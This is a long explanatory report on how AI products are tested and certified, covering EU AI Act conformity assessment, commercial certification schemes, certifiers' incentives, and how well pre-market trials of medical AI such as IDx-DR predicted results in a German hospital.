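It is important to know who makes choices like these. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that the AI committee's minutes and membership list could not be made public because of data protection and copyright. Anyone interested could apply to join the committee through their national standards body.

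The group complained to the European Ombudsman that July. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the public should know who drafts harmonised standards because they count as part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the minutes and working documents public. CEN and CENELEC say that the committee has attracted the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far, including small companies, academics and campaign groups, and that a special task group helps newcomers take part.

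In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it has no power over the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. Although the Commission accepts a duty to monitor the process in detail, it had told the campaigners that its digital department held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

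In 2024 the EU Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of finished harmonised standards. The court did not decide whether this interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

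Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. But two days later she asked the Commission to get more openness from the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The case for publishing experts' affiliations is strong. Without them, if a committee dropped a limit on missed pedestrians, readers of the finished standard could not tell that most of the experts present worked for camera makers. Publishing full minutes is harder to justify, since experts may be less willing to compromise when their employers and rivals can read every remark. Joining a national committee is a poor substitute for either kind of publication, because a large company can spare the time more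 easily than a trade union can. The rules may soon change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a Commission proposal to replace the 2012 regulation that governs European standard-setting.

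## What does the EU AI Act require before a system is sold, and who checks?

A provider does not have to follow a harmonised standard, but it must still meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, a provider will have to test such a system before selling it in the EU, keep records of the tests and tell buyers how accurate the system is. In most of the areas the Act lists, the provider will itself check whether it has met the requirements.

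### Which systems, and from when

Some systems are high-risk because of what they do. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and border control, and the European Commission gives software that scores exams or sorts CVs as examples. Other systems, such as AI for robot-assisted surgery, are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product.

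A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it falls in a listed area, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which probably include most software that ranks job applicants.

The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

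Some systems sold after those dates will still be exempt. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline, although the exemption is less useful for software that needs frequent updates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

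The forklift camera comes under different rules because the 2026 amendment left AI in machinery to the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission has to add requirements to that regulation that give a similar level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards.

### What the provider must test and record

Article 9 legally requires testing before sale. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, according to the *Article 9* page of the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act. A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may happen, such as one missed person in 100, so it works as a pass mark.

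This test is part of a wider duty to manage risk. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who judges this, but the provider will do so first. The article also doesn't require the provider to calculate the threshold from the acceptable risk, which Nessler and colleagues wanted regulators to enforce.

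Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

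Outsiders can check a declared figure. If the instructions for a face-matching system state a miss rate of 0.5% and a buyer measures 4%, the buyer has evidence to take to the authorities. However, the instructions go to the organisation using the system, so the people it is used on may never see them.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system, so a provider that has tested a hiring tool only on Dutch CVs would struggle to justify selling it in Portugal. The Act defines test data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, but the provider can carry out this evaluation itself.

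Article 11 requires technical documentation before the sale. Annex IV requires it to include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics and the reasons for choosing them. It must also include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. An inspector could use the dates to check whether the provider set its pass mark before the test. If "all" includes reports on rejected versions, the inspector could also see how many versions the provider tried before one passed. Smaller companies can use a simplified documentation form.

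### What has the Commission done about benchmarks?

Article 15 also requires the Commission to work with measurement organisations to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Joint Research Centre's review of the flaws in AI benchmarks is probably the most relevant work so far. The centre has also published six outside studies on assessing general-purpose AI models (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work with the Commission's AI Office on how much testing is enough for the most advanced of these models.

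This research may improve testing methods, but it doesn't give a company that sells hiring software a test to run. The Act only requires the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks "as appropriate", with no deadline and no list of products that need them.

### Who carries out the assessment?

The Act has two conformity assessment procedures of its own. In the first, called internal control, the provider itself confirms that its quality management system and technical documentation meet the requirements. In the second, a notified body examines both. Article 43 determines which procedure the listed uses follow, while regulated products follow the procedures in the laws that regulate them.

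| Type of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places | The provider or a notified body if the provider has applied harmonised standards in full, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
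| Machinery | Depends on the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

Most of the harmonised standards don't exist yet, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications in their place, so for now the provider of a biometric system could not choose internal control. If the police or immigration authorities are going to use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

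Some product laws allow a manufacturer to avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment keeps that option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

A company can assess its own hiring software, although a lift needs an outside assessor. The reason given in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, is that certifiers' experience is mostly in product safety. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Certifiers' inexperience is a fair reason to delay outside assessment but not to rule it out permanently, because they can't gain experience with hiring software without assessing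 it.

### What can a notified body do?

Under Annex VII, the notified body starts with the provider's documents and, where relevant, gets full access to the training and test data. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can request access to the trained model only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking the system, and it must give reasons.

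These powers allow the notified body to test a system rigorously, but it doesn't have to use them all. If it is satisfied with the provider's tests, it can issue a certificate without running its own. The certificate is officially called a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", and the assessment behind it may cover only the documentation.

The provider must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to apply to several at once and keep the best result. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

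After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. The provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A system that continues to learn after the sale can change without a new assessment if the provider described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

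### The CE mark and the presumption of conformity

After either procedure, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark to state that the system meets the legal requirements. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears after the mark. A buyer who sees a CE mark without a number on a hiring tool should therefore assume that only the provider has checked it.

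A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities can still challenge the provider, but they need evidence that the system falls short. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to show how its system meets each requirement.

Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286, the only harmonised standard available so far, covers quality management, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate enough. If a future accuracy standard sets no minimum level of accuracy, a maker that follows its method could benefit from the presumption even if its system performs poorly.

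### A hiring tool and an X-ray reader

Suppose a company makes software that reads applications for nursing jobs and selects the ones a recruiter should see. The tool profiles people in employment, an area the Act lists, so it is high-risk. The company decides that the tool may overlook at most 5% of qualified applicants, and sets the same limit for men, women and people with foreign diplomas. It collects test applications from each country where it plans to sell the tool. If it can't check for bias in any other way, it may also use sensitive data such as ethnicity, but it must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

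The company then runs the test, completes the documentation and writes the results into the instructions for use. It carries out the internal control procedure, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider needs to see the test before the tool goes on sale. Afterwards, a national authority can require the company to show that the tool complies. If the company built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the tool instead.

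Software that marks suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays is also high-risk under the AI Act, because EU medical device law already requires a notified body to assess it. The manufacturer prepares one set of technical documentation for both laws, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical assessment. In the earlier example of such a system, the model had learned to recognise the chest drains of patients who were already being treated. A notified body with access to the test images could notice the drains and ask for another test on untreated patients.

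Notified bodies for medical devices can assess AI under their existing status if authorities have checked their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The manufacturer doesn't yet know exactly which AI requirements will apply, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product laws already offer equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. Until August 2028, the software has to meet medical device law but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

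### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a provider can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before selling it. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include tests in real conditions. Each EU state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The AI Office may also set up one at EU level, with priority for smaller companies.

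For the hiring tool, a sandbox could provide applications from real vacancies, which are better test cases than CVs the company collected or invented. Taking part in a sandbox doesn't replace the conformity assessment, but the provider can use the authority's report as evidence. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) reports fears that a sandbox won't protect companies from penalties under other laws, such as medical device law, and finds relatively few success stories so far.

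### Does the Act set a testable level of quality?

In 2023, Nessler and colleagues warned that the draft Act would create an illusion of trust, because it required procedures and documents without guaranteeing that a system worked. The final text requires thresholds set in advance and a declared level of accuracy, but both rules were already in the Commission's 2021 proposal in almost the same words, so they were not a response to the criticism. The clause encouraging benchmarks was added later.

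These rules leave the hiring tool's maker a lot of freedom in how it tests. Suppose the maker tests the tool on applications from 20 qualified nurses and it selects all 20. The maker declares that the tool finds 100% of qualified applicants, although its true miss rate could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). Articles 9 to 15 set no minimum number of cases, no confidence level and no requirement to draw cases at random. An authority could object that 20 applications are not "sufficiently representative", but it would have to rely on that general wording, probably after the tool was in use.

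The maker also chooses what to measure. A rival could report how often its tool agrees with recruiters' past decisions, and score 95% partly by copying their prejudices. Each company could call its figure "accuracy", and a buyer would learn very little by comparing the two. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's rules on both those subjects.

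The criticism is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can test a system against the Act. Once a provider has declared a level of accuracy, others can check whether the system meets it. But the provider chooses that level, and the Act requires only that it be "appropriate".

Defenders of the Act can reply, as with general standards, that one law can't set numbers for every use. The same articles cover exam scoring, border control and surgical robots. An error limit of 1% could be dangerously high for a surgical robot but impossible to meet when marking essays, where human examiners often disagree.

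This reply justifies leaving error limits out of the law, but not leaving out rules on evidence. The Act could have required every provider to state how many test cases it used, how it selected them and how uncertain the result was. This would have added almost no work, since a provider needs the same information to judge its own test.

### The United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act, so the checks depend on the product and sometimes on the city. The FDA reviews the evidence for software like the X-ray reader before it goes on sale, whereas the EU leaves this to notified bodies. Hiring software needs no federal approval, but in 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results, including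 how the tool's selection rates differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. The EU doesn't require an outside check for hiring tools. The New York audit doesn't cover whether the tool picks good candidates, though, and the law sets no pass mark for bias.

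## How does a certifier examine an AI product, and what does the certificate say?

A company can have an AI product certified even when no law requires it, for instance to reassure cautious buyers. Several certifiers already offer this, using requirements they wrote or compiled while the European standards were unfinished. These certifiers claim different things in their certificates, and buyers can easily confuse the claims.

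| Type of certificate | What the certifier confirms | What this means for the forklift camera |
|---|---|---|
| Product | This version met set requirements for a defined use | The camera misses no more people than its limit allows |
| Process | The developer followed set steps when building and testing | The company wrote down its requirements, tested against them and kept records |
| Management system | The organisation manages its AI work in an orderly way | The company has AI policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews risks |

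### From application to certificate

The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz have been developing a catalogue for auditing finished machine-learning products since 2019. The Software Competence Center Hagenberg, an Austrian research centre, joined them in 2022. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, who want products tested on random samples, worked on the catalogue.

Under the procedure described in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), the maker of the forklift camera would first receive a list of requirements and look for gaps in its own work. At a kick-off meeting, the maker and the auditors would agree on the scope, such as which software version to assess and in what kind of warehouse. The auditors would then read the documentation and interview the people responsible for each process. After that, they would carry out a technical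 inspection, checking test reports, measurement results and plans for monitoring the camera in use.

The auditors' written report lists what they checked and how, and separates substantial failings from minor ones. If the camera passes, it gets a certificate valid for three years, with a follow-up audit every year and after any major change.

The audit is stricter for products whose failure could do more harm. Level 1 covers products that can't hurt anyone, level 2 those that could cause limited, temporary injuries, level 3 those that could kill someone, and level 4 those that could kill many people. The 2021 catalogue covered only levels 1 and 2, so TÜV AUSTRIA could not have used it to certify a forklift camera, whose failure could kill someone.

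The level also determines who has to be present at the tests. From level 2, the developer must show that the product works in a field test with entirely new data, but an independent party has to supervise that test only from level 3. A less dangerous product can therefore be certified on tests that the developer ran alone. Winter and colleagues also remark that it is often more constructive for auditors to check that a process exists than to verify that it is correct. This is practical, but it makes a product certificate more like a process certificate.

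### What do the auditors find?

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the catalogue and lists typical mistakes from TÜV AUSTRIA's audits. Some developers had put images from the same video into both the training data and the test data. Others had imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real examples. Some had tested a product only in German-speaking countries although they meant to sell it across Europe. The list doesn't include how common each mistake was, but a buyer who saw only the final score would probably have missed all of them.

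Some leaks are harder to spot. Suppose a developer trains a model to recognise birds by their calls, and the recordings of each species come from a different website. If one site compresses its audio files and another doesn't, the model can learn to recognise the file format. It will score well on test recordings from the same websites but fail in a forest. An auditor can find this leak by asking where the recordings came from.

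The catalogue also requires a statistical test against each pass mark. With a pass mark of 90%, for example, a system that gets 94 of 100 cases right fails, but one that gets 188 of 200 right passes.

Buyers also need to know how the tester chose the test cases. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that checks painted metal parts for scratches, where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If the system judged every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it would score about 80% on a random sample but 50% on a test with equal numbers of each colour.

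Unlike a logo on the box, a useful certificate for the forklift camera would therefore state the software version, the operating domain, the sampling method, the pass mark, and the result (six misses in 3,000 approaches).

TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate also has less official standing than the word "certificate" suggests. Schweighofer and colleagues say the scheme is neither accredited nor part of the assessment by notified bodies under the AI Act. They expect it to meet the coming standards, but for now the certificate certifies only that a product meets TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue.

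### Certifying an updated product

A product generally loses its certificate if the company changes the certified model. The company can have each new version tested, but the certifier then has to account for the repeated attempts.

Schweighofer and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted risk among the planned updates. Suppose the camera's maker plans five updates, and the certifier accepts a 5% chance that at least one inadequate version passes. Each update receives one percentage point. If the first update passes, its point carries over, so the certifier can test the second at 2%. If the second fails, both points are lost and the third starts again at 1%. If the camera may miss at most 1% of people, the shortest possible test takes 459 fresh cases at the 1% level and 390 at the 2% level. A company whose updates keep passing can therefore use smaller tests, but it has to decide in advance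 how many updates it will make.

### An automated test pipeline

Frequent updates are also a reason to automate the tests. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which Forster, Schilling and colleagues presented at the SAIA 2024 symposium, describes a scheme they developed with the Swiss certifier CertX. They used 38 standards, laws and guidance documents to write a list of objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". For example, to meet the objective of defining performance metrics, a company has to choose metrics for each task, state the performance it expects and justify its choice.

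A software pipeline then does part of the checking. Whenever a developer changes the model's code or data, the pipeline retrains the model, tests it for qualities such as robustness and explainability, and stores the results with the version that produced them. Developers can use the pipeline as they work, and a certifier can use it to examine a client's model. Forster and colleagues tried the methods on a classifier for skin lesions and a detector for vehicles on construction sites.

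The stored records would make it harder for a company to hide failed versions. However, developers see the results after every change, so the certifier would still need a sealed test set outside the pipeline. The version that Forster and colleagues describe has 62 objectives for human oversight but only two for safety, and its sections on fairness and data governance were still to come. The two trials show that the tools can run on real systems, but not whether the scheme would reject a dangerous one.

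### Certifying the process

The French national testing laboratory LNE certifies how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI that uses machine learning. According to agrifoodTEF's *Certification of AI processes by LNE*, the applicant submits its technical documents, LNE reviews them and carries out an audit, and a committee reads the file before the decision. LNE returns for follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew the certificate after three years.

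An auditor can check that the forklift company chose its metrics before testing and monitors the camera after the sale. But LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* explains that the scheme does not set requirements for particular AI functions, which depend on the use. A company could follow every step and still choose a limit that allows the camera to miss 10% of people.

LNE's own publicity blurs this distinction. On the page, LNE lists guaranteeing the performance of algorithms as one of the developers' needs that certification meets, and it quotes a manager at the construction company Colas who speaks of certifying the company's "solution", Infracare. A buyer could easily take this to mean that LNE had measured how well Infracare works.

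### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is less directly about the product because it covers how a company manages AI. Suppose the forklift company has an AI policy, names a person responsible for each risk and reviews its work every year. Its staff find that the camera misses 4% of people in dark clothing, record the problem, judge the risk acceptable under the company's own criteria and plan a fix for next year. The auditor can question the criteria or check that the company follows its plan, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate. The company could therefore keep its certificate even though the camera fails the 0.5% limit for workers in dark clothing.

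Real certificates have similar limits. LL-C (2026), a certification body, issued one to Auditdata, a Danish company that makes hearing-care software and equipment. It covers the use of AI in software development, product improvement, consulting and internal work. The certificate runs from April 2026 to April 2029 and "does not authorize the labeling of products", so a clinic can't use it as evidence that an Auditdata hearing test is accurate.

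A certificate can be more misleading when its scope names products. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2025 that it had passed the first surveillance audit of its ISO/IEC 42001 certification with no findings. The certification covers services such as Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents. "No findings" means that the auditors found no failings in how AWS manages its AI, but a bank can't learn from that result how often Textract misreads a digit.

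Management-system certificates can still be useful alongside product tests, because a product test covers only one version and a well-run organisation is more likely to notice when a later version goes wrong.

### Where can a company get an independent test?

A provider can also pay for a test without seeking a certificate. LNE reports that it has carried out more than 900 evaluations of AI systems, including language, image-processing and robotic systems. In Austria, TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners founded the company TRUSTIFAI in 2023 to offer testing based on the catalogue.

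The EU and its member states also fund four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, networks of laboratories and real sites where companies can try out AI products before selling them. They cover farming and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. A company could test a weeding robot on a working farm, and the manufacturing network, AI-MATTERS, would be the natural place to test the forklift camera.

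These networks offer more than physical tests. agrifoodTEF, the farming network, offers LNE's process certification, which its catalogue lists partly as a "desk assessment". A company that says it went to a test facility may therefore not have had its product tested. If it did pay for a test, it may be free to publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

### Who pays the certifier?

Companies usually pay the certifiers that assess them, and they can choose which certifier to use. A certifier that rejects the forklift camera may lose three years of follow-up audits, and work on the maker's other products, to a more lenient rival. The people a forklift might hit pay nothing and have no say in the choice. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), warns that such a "race to the bottom" could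 produce unfounded certificates and damage trust in sound ones.

Companies can also influence the requirements. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that the consultancy Axionable helped LNE develop the framework for its process certification, along with Orange, Thales, Michelin and others. LNE now quotes Axionable's president on its page about the competitive advantages of certification. Involving developers is reasonable because they know which requirements are practical. LNE also consulted evaluators and users and invited public comments. But a developer has little reason to propose a requirement that its own work would fail.

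A certifier's reputation gives it a reason to be strict, since a certificate is worth little if buyers know that its issuer approves everything. This incentive is strongest when buyers learn of failures soon, which they may not if the failures are rare or hidden.

### The PIP breast implants

Europe's best-known failure of this kind involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV AUSTRIA, was PIP's notified body and had approved its quality system. According to the facts before the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and it neither examined business records nor had the implants tested.

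By the time French inspectors found the unauthorised gel in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. In 2013 a French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

Courts disagreed about the certifier's responsibility. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for liability to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the patient's claim.

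A commercial court in Toulon, France, found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, so the case is weak evidence about how certifiers treat honest companies. But it shows that approving a company's quality system is little assurance if nobody examines the product. A dishonest AI company could similarly show auditors one model and sell another. If the model is installed on the camera, a certifier can record a digital fingerprint of the tested file and compare it with the file on a camera bought in a shop. This is much harder when the model runs on the provider's servers.

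### Do the safeguards work?

Accreditation is the usual check on certifiers. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard on the competence and rigour of bodies that certify AI management systems. By then, certifiers had been able to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for 19 months, as the consultancy Tesseract Academy points out. American, British and Dutch bodies have now accredited the British certifier BSI (2026) for this work. In its publicity on ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, BSI warns of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors, though it would benefit if buyers avoided them.

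An accreditation body can suspend a poor certifier, but it checks only a sample of the certifier's work. The German authorities had designated TÜV Rheinland as a notified body, but this official approval didn't prevent the PIP failure.

Liability should give certifiers a reason to be careful, but the PIP case shows how slow and unpredictable it can be. The Paris ruling came 11 years after inspectors found the gel. EU medical device law now promotes careful certification more directly, by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

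Publishing certificates helps buyers detect fake ones. IAF (2025), the international association of accreditation bodies, promotes a database called CertSearch where companies can verify accredited certificates. However, Tesseract Academy found that users can't list all the certificates one certifier has issued, which makes it hard to spot a certifier that approves nearly everyone. A register would be more useful if it also included test results, refusals and withdrawn certificates.

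The best evidence on certifiers' incentives comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

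The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment didn't measure how much each one contributed. Testing an AI product also takes more judgement than measuring smoke. Even so, the result is a good reason to try the same approach with AI, starting with high-risk systems. A regulator could collect the fees, assign the certifiers and have a second laboratory repeat a sample of their tests.

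### How many AI products have certificates?

Nobody seems to publish a count of certified AI products. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Austria’s first AI testing and qualification hub* mentions successful projects in health care, industry and the car sector, but gives no number. Some certificates for individual products cover something other than performance. For example, TÜV SÜD's *Certification of ethics in AI applications* announces its first certificate under an ethics scheme, for software that automates customs clearance. A full count would also have to include medical devices and other products that contain AI but are certified under older laws.

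The figures for management systems are only slightly better. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 organisations with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by mid-2026, and notes that ISO keeps no official global count. This fits BSI's statement in April 2026 that only a small number of organisations had been certified. By comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. The survey covers 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them.

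Weak demand probably explains part of the gap. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), an expert group convened by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute found that certifiers and developers invest little because they see few signs that buyers want certificates. Buyers can hardly ask for a product certificate if few certifiers offer one and no agreed standard defines what it should cover.

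## How well do pre-market tests of medical AI predict results in clinics?

Medicine is a good field for checking whether pre-market tests work, because researchers have retested some products after hospitals began using them. A careful trial can predict a product's accuracy fairly well if clinics use the product as the trial did, but most medical AI reaches the market on weaker evidence.

### The IDx-DR trial

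Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices any loss of sight. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's office and reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. In 2017 the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten US primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then operated the system. Certified photographers took a second, more detailed set of images, which experts in Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's results.

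The company IDx paid for the trial, and IDx's founder was the lead author. But a separate company locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the results from IDx until the end. The trial had most of what Nessler and colleagues ask for, including a defined group of patients, targets set in advance and fresh cases, although the ten practices were not a random sample.

The targets, which IDx had discussed with the FDA, were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. It detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. (The reported specificity is slightly higher than these counts imply because the researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients and corrected for this.)

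The two targets applied to the measured scores. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial ruled out 75% but not 85%. The rule for the forklift camera requires the confidence bound to clear the pass mark, so IDx-DR would have failed a pass mark of 85% for sensitivity under that rule. To pass with the same score, it would have needed a trial with about 900 people who had the disease, and this trial had 198.

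The main figures also leave out 33 people whose photographs the software rejected for poor quality. Ten of them had the disease. If those ten count as missed, the sensitivity falls to 173 out of 208, or 83%, though a careful clinic would refer such patients to a specialist anyway. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. Even if the software was wrong about all of them, the sensitivity would be 80.7%, and the trial would still have ruled out a sensitivity as low as 75%.

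An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. One likely reason for the drop is that the laboratory experts graded the same photographs as the software, whereas the Wisconsin experts could see more than twice as much of the retina. In a Dutch study cited in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such systems, IDx-DR's sensitivity also varied with the grading standard, from 79% to 91%.

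### The same product in a German hospital

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, in 2020 and 2021. It gave no result for more than a third of them.

| | US trial | Karlsburg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People with no known diabetic eye disease | Hospital patients with diabetes, with or without known eye disease |
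| Cameras | One model | Two models |
| If the software rejected the photographs | Up to three attempts, then eye drops to widen the pupils and up to three more | No further attempts and no drops |
| Patients with no result | 4% | 37% |

Hunfeld and colleagues chose these rules to imitate a busy practice without an eye doctor. In the US trial, 24% of participants needed the drops, so the stricter rules probably explain much of the difference. Experience with the camera also mattered. For one medical student, 47% of photographs were unusable on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% were unusable after a break of more than six months.

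Missing results were more common among the people who most needed the test. Staff couldn't get a full set of images from 10.5% of all patients, but from 37% of those with severe disease in the left eye. A clinic that looked only at the software's accuracy on usable photographs would not notice this.

When the software gave a result, it recognised 94.4% of severe cases. It was less accurate at assigning exact grades, which the US trial had not tested because the system gave only a yes-or-no answer there. It agreed with an eye doctor's examination in 54.2% of cases, chose a more severe grade in 41.0% and a milder one in 4.8%. Some of the apparent overestimates could be real damage that the doctors missed. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33% to 73% of cases. But doctors who graded the same photographs also thought that the software had overestimated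 the disease in 43.6% of patients. Overestimating the disease is safer for patients than underestimating it, but it sends more of them to specialists unnecessarily.

### The usual route to market

IDx-DR was the first product of its kind, so its manufacturer had to show that it was safe and effective in its own right. Most medical AI in the United States takes the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often by testing the software on stored images. The earlier product may not have had a clinical trial either, so successive products can reach the market with the same gap in evidence.

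A test on stored images can be sound if the images are a random sample of the intended patients and the developer has never seen them, but it leaves out everything that happens before the image reaches the software. When IDx-DR was used in Karlsburg, the main problem was getting usable photographs, especially from older patients and those with small pupils or cataracts. A test on stored images would probably have missed this problem.

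By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of them to a registered clinical trial. They found three in radiology, which accounts for 78% of the devices. These are probably undercounts, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a "clinical performance study", a broader category than a registered trial, for 505 of 903 devices.

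Buyers often can't tell how good these studies were. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, most of the FDA's public summaries don't state the study design, and those that do mostly describe studies of past records. In a review of heart-scan software, *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* points out that clearance doesn't guarantee that competing products will give the same answer for the same patient.

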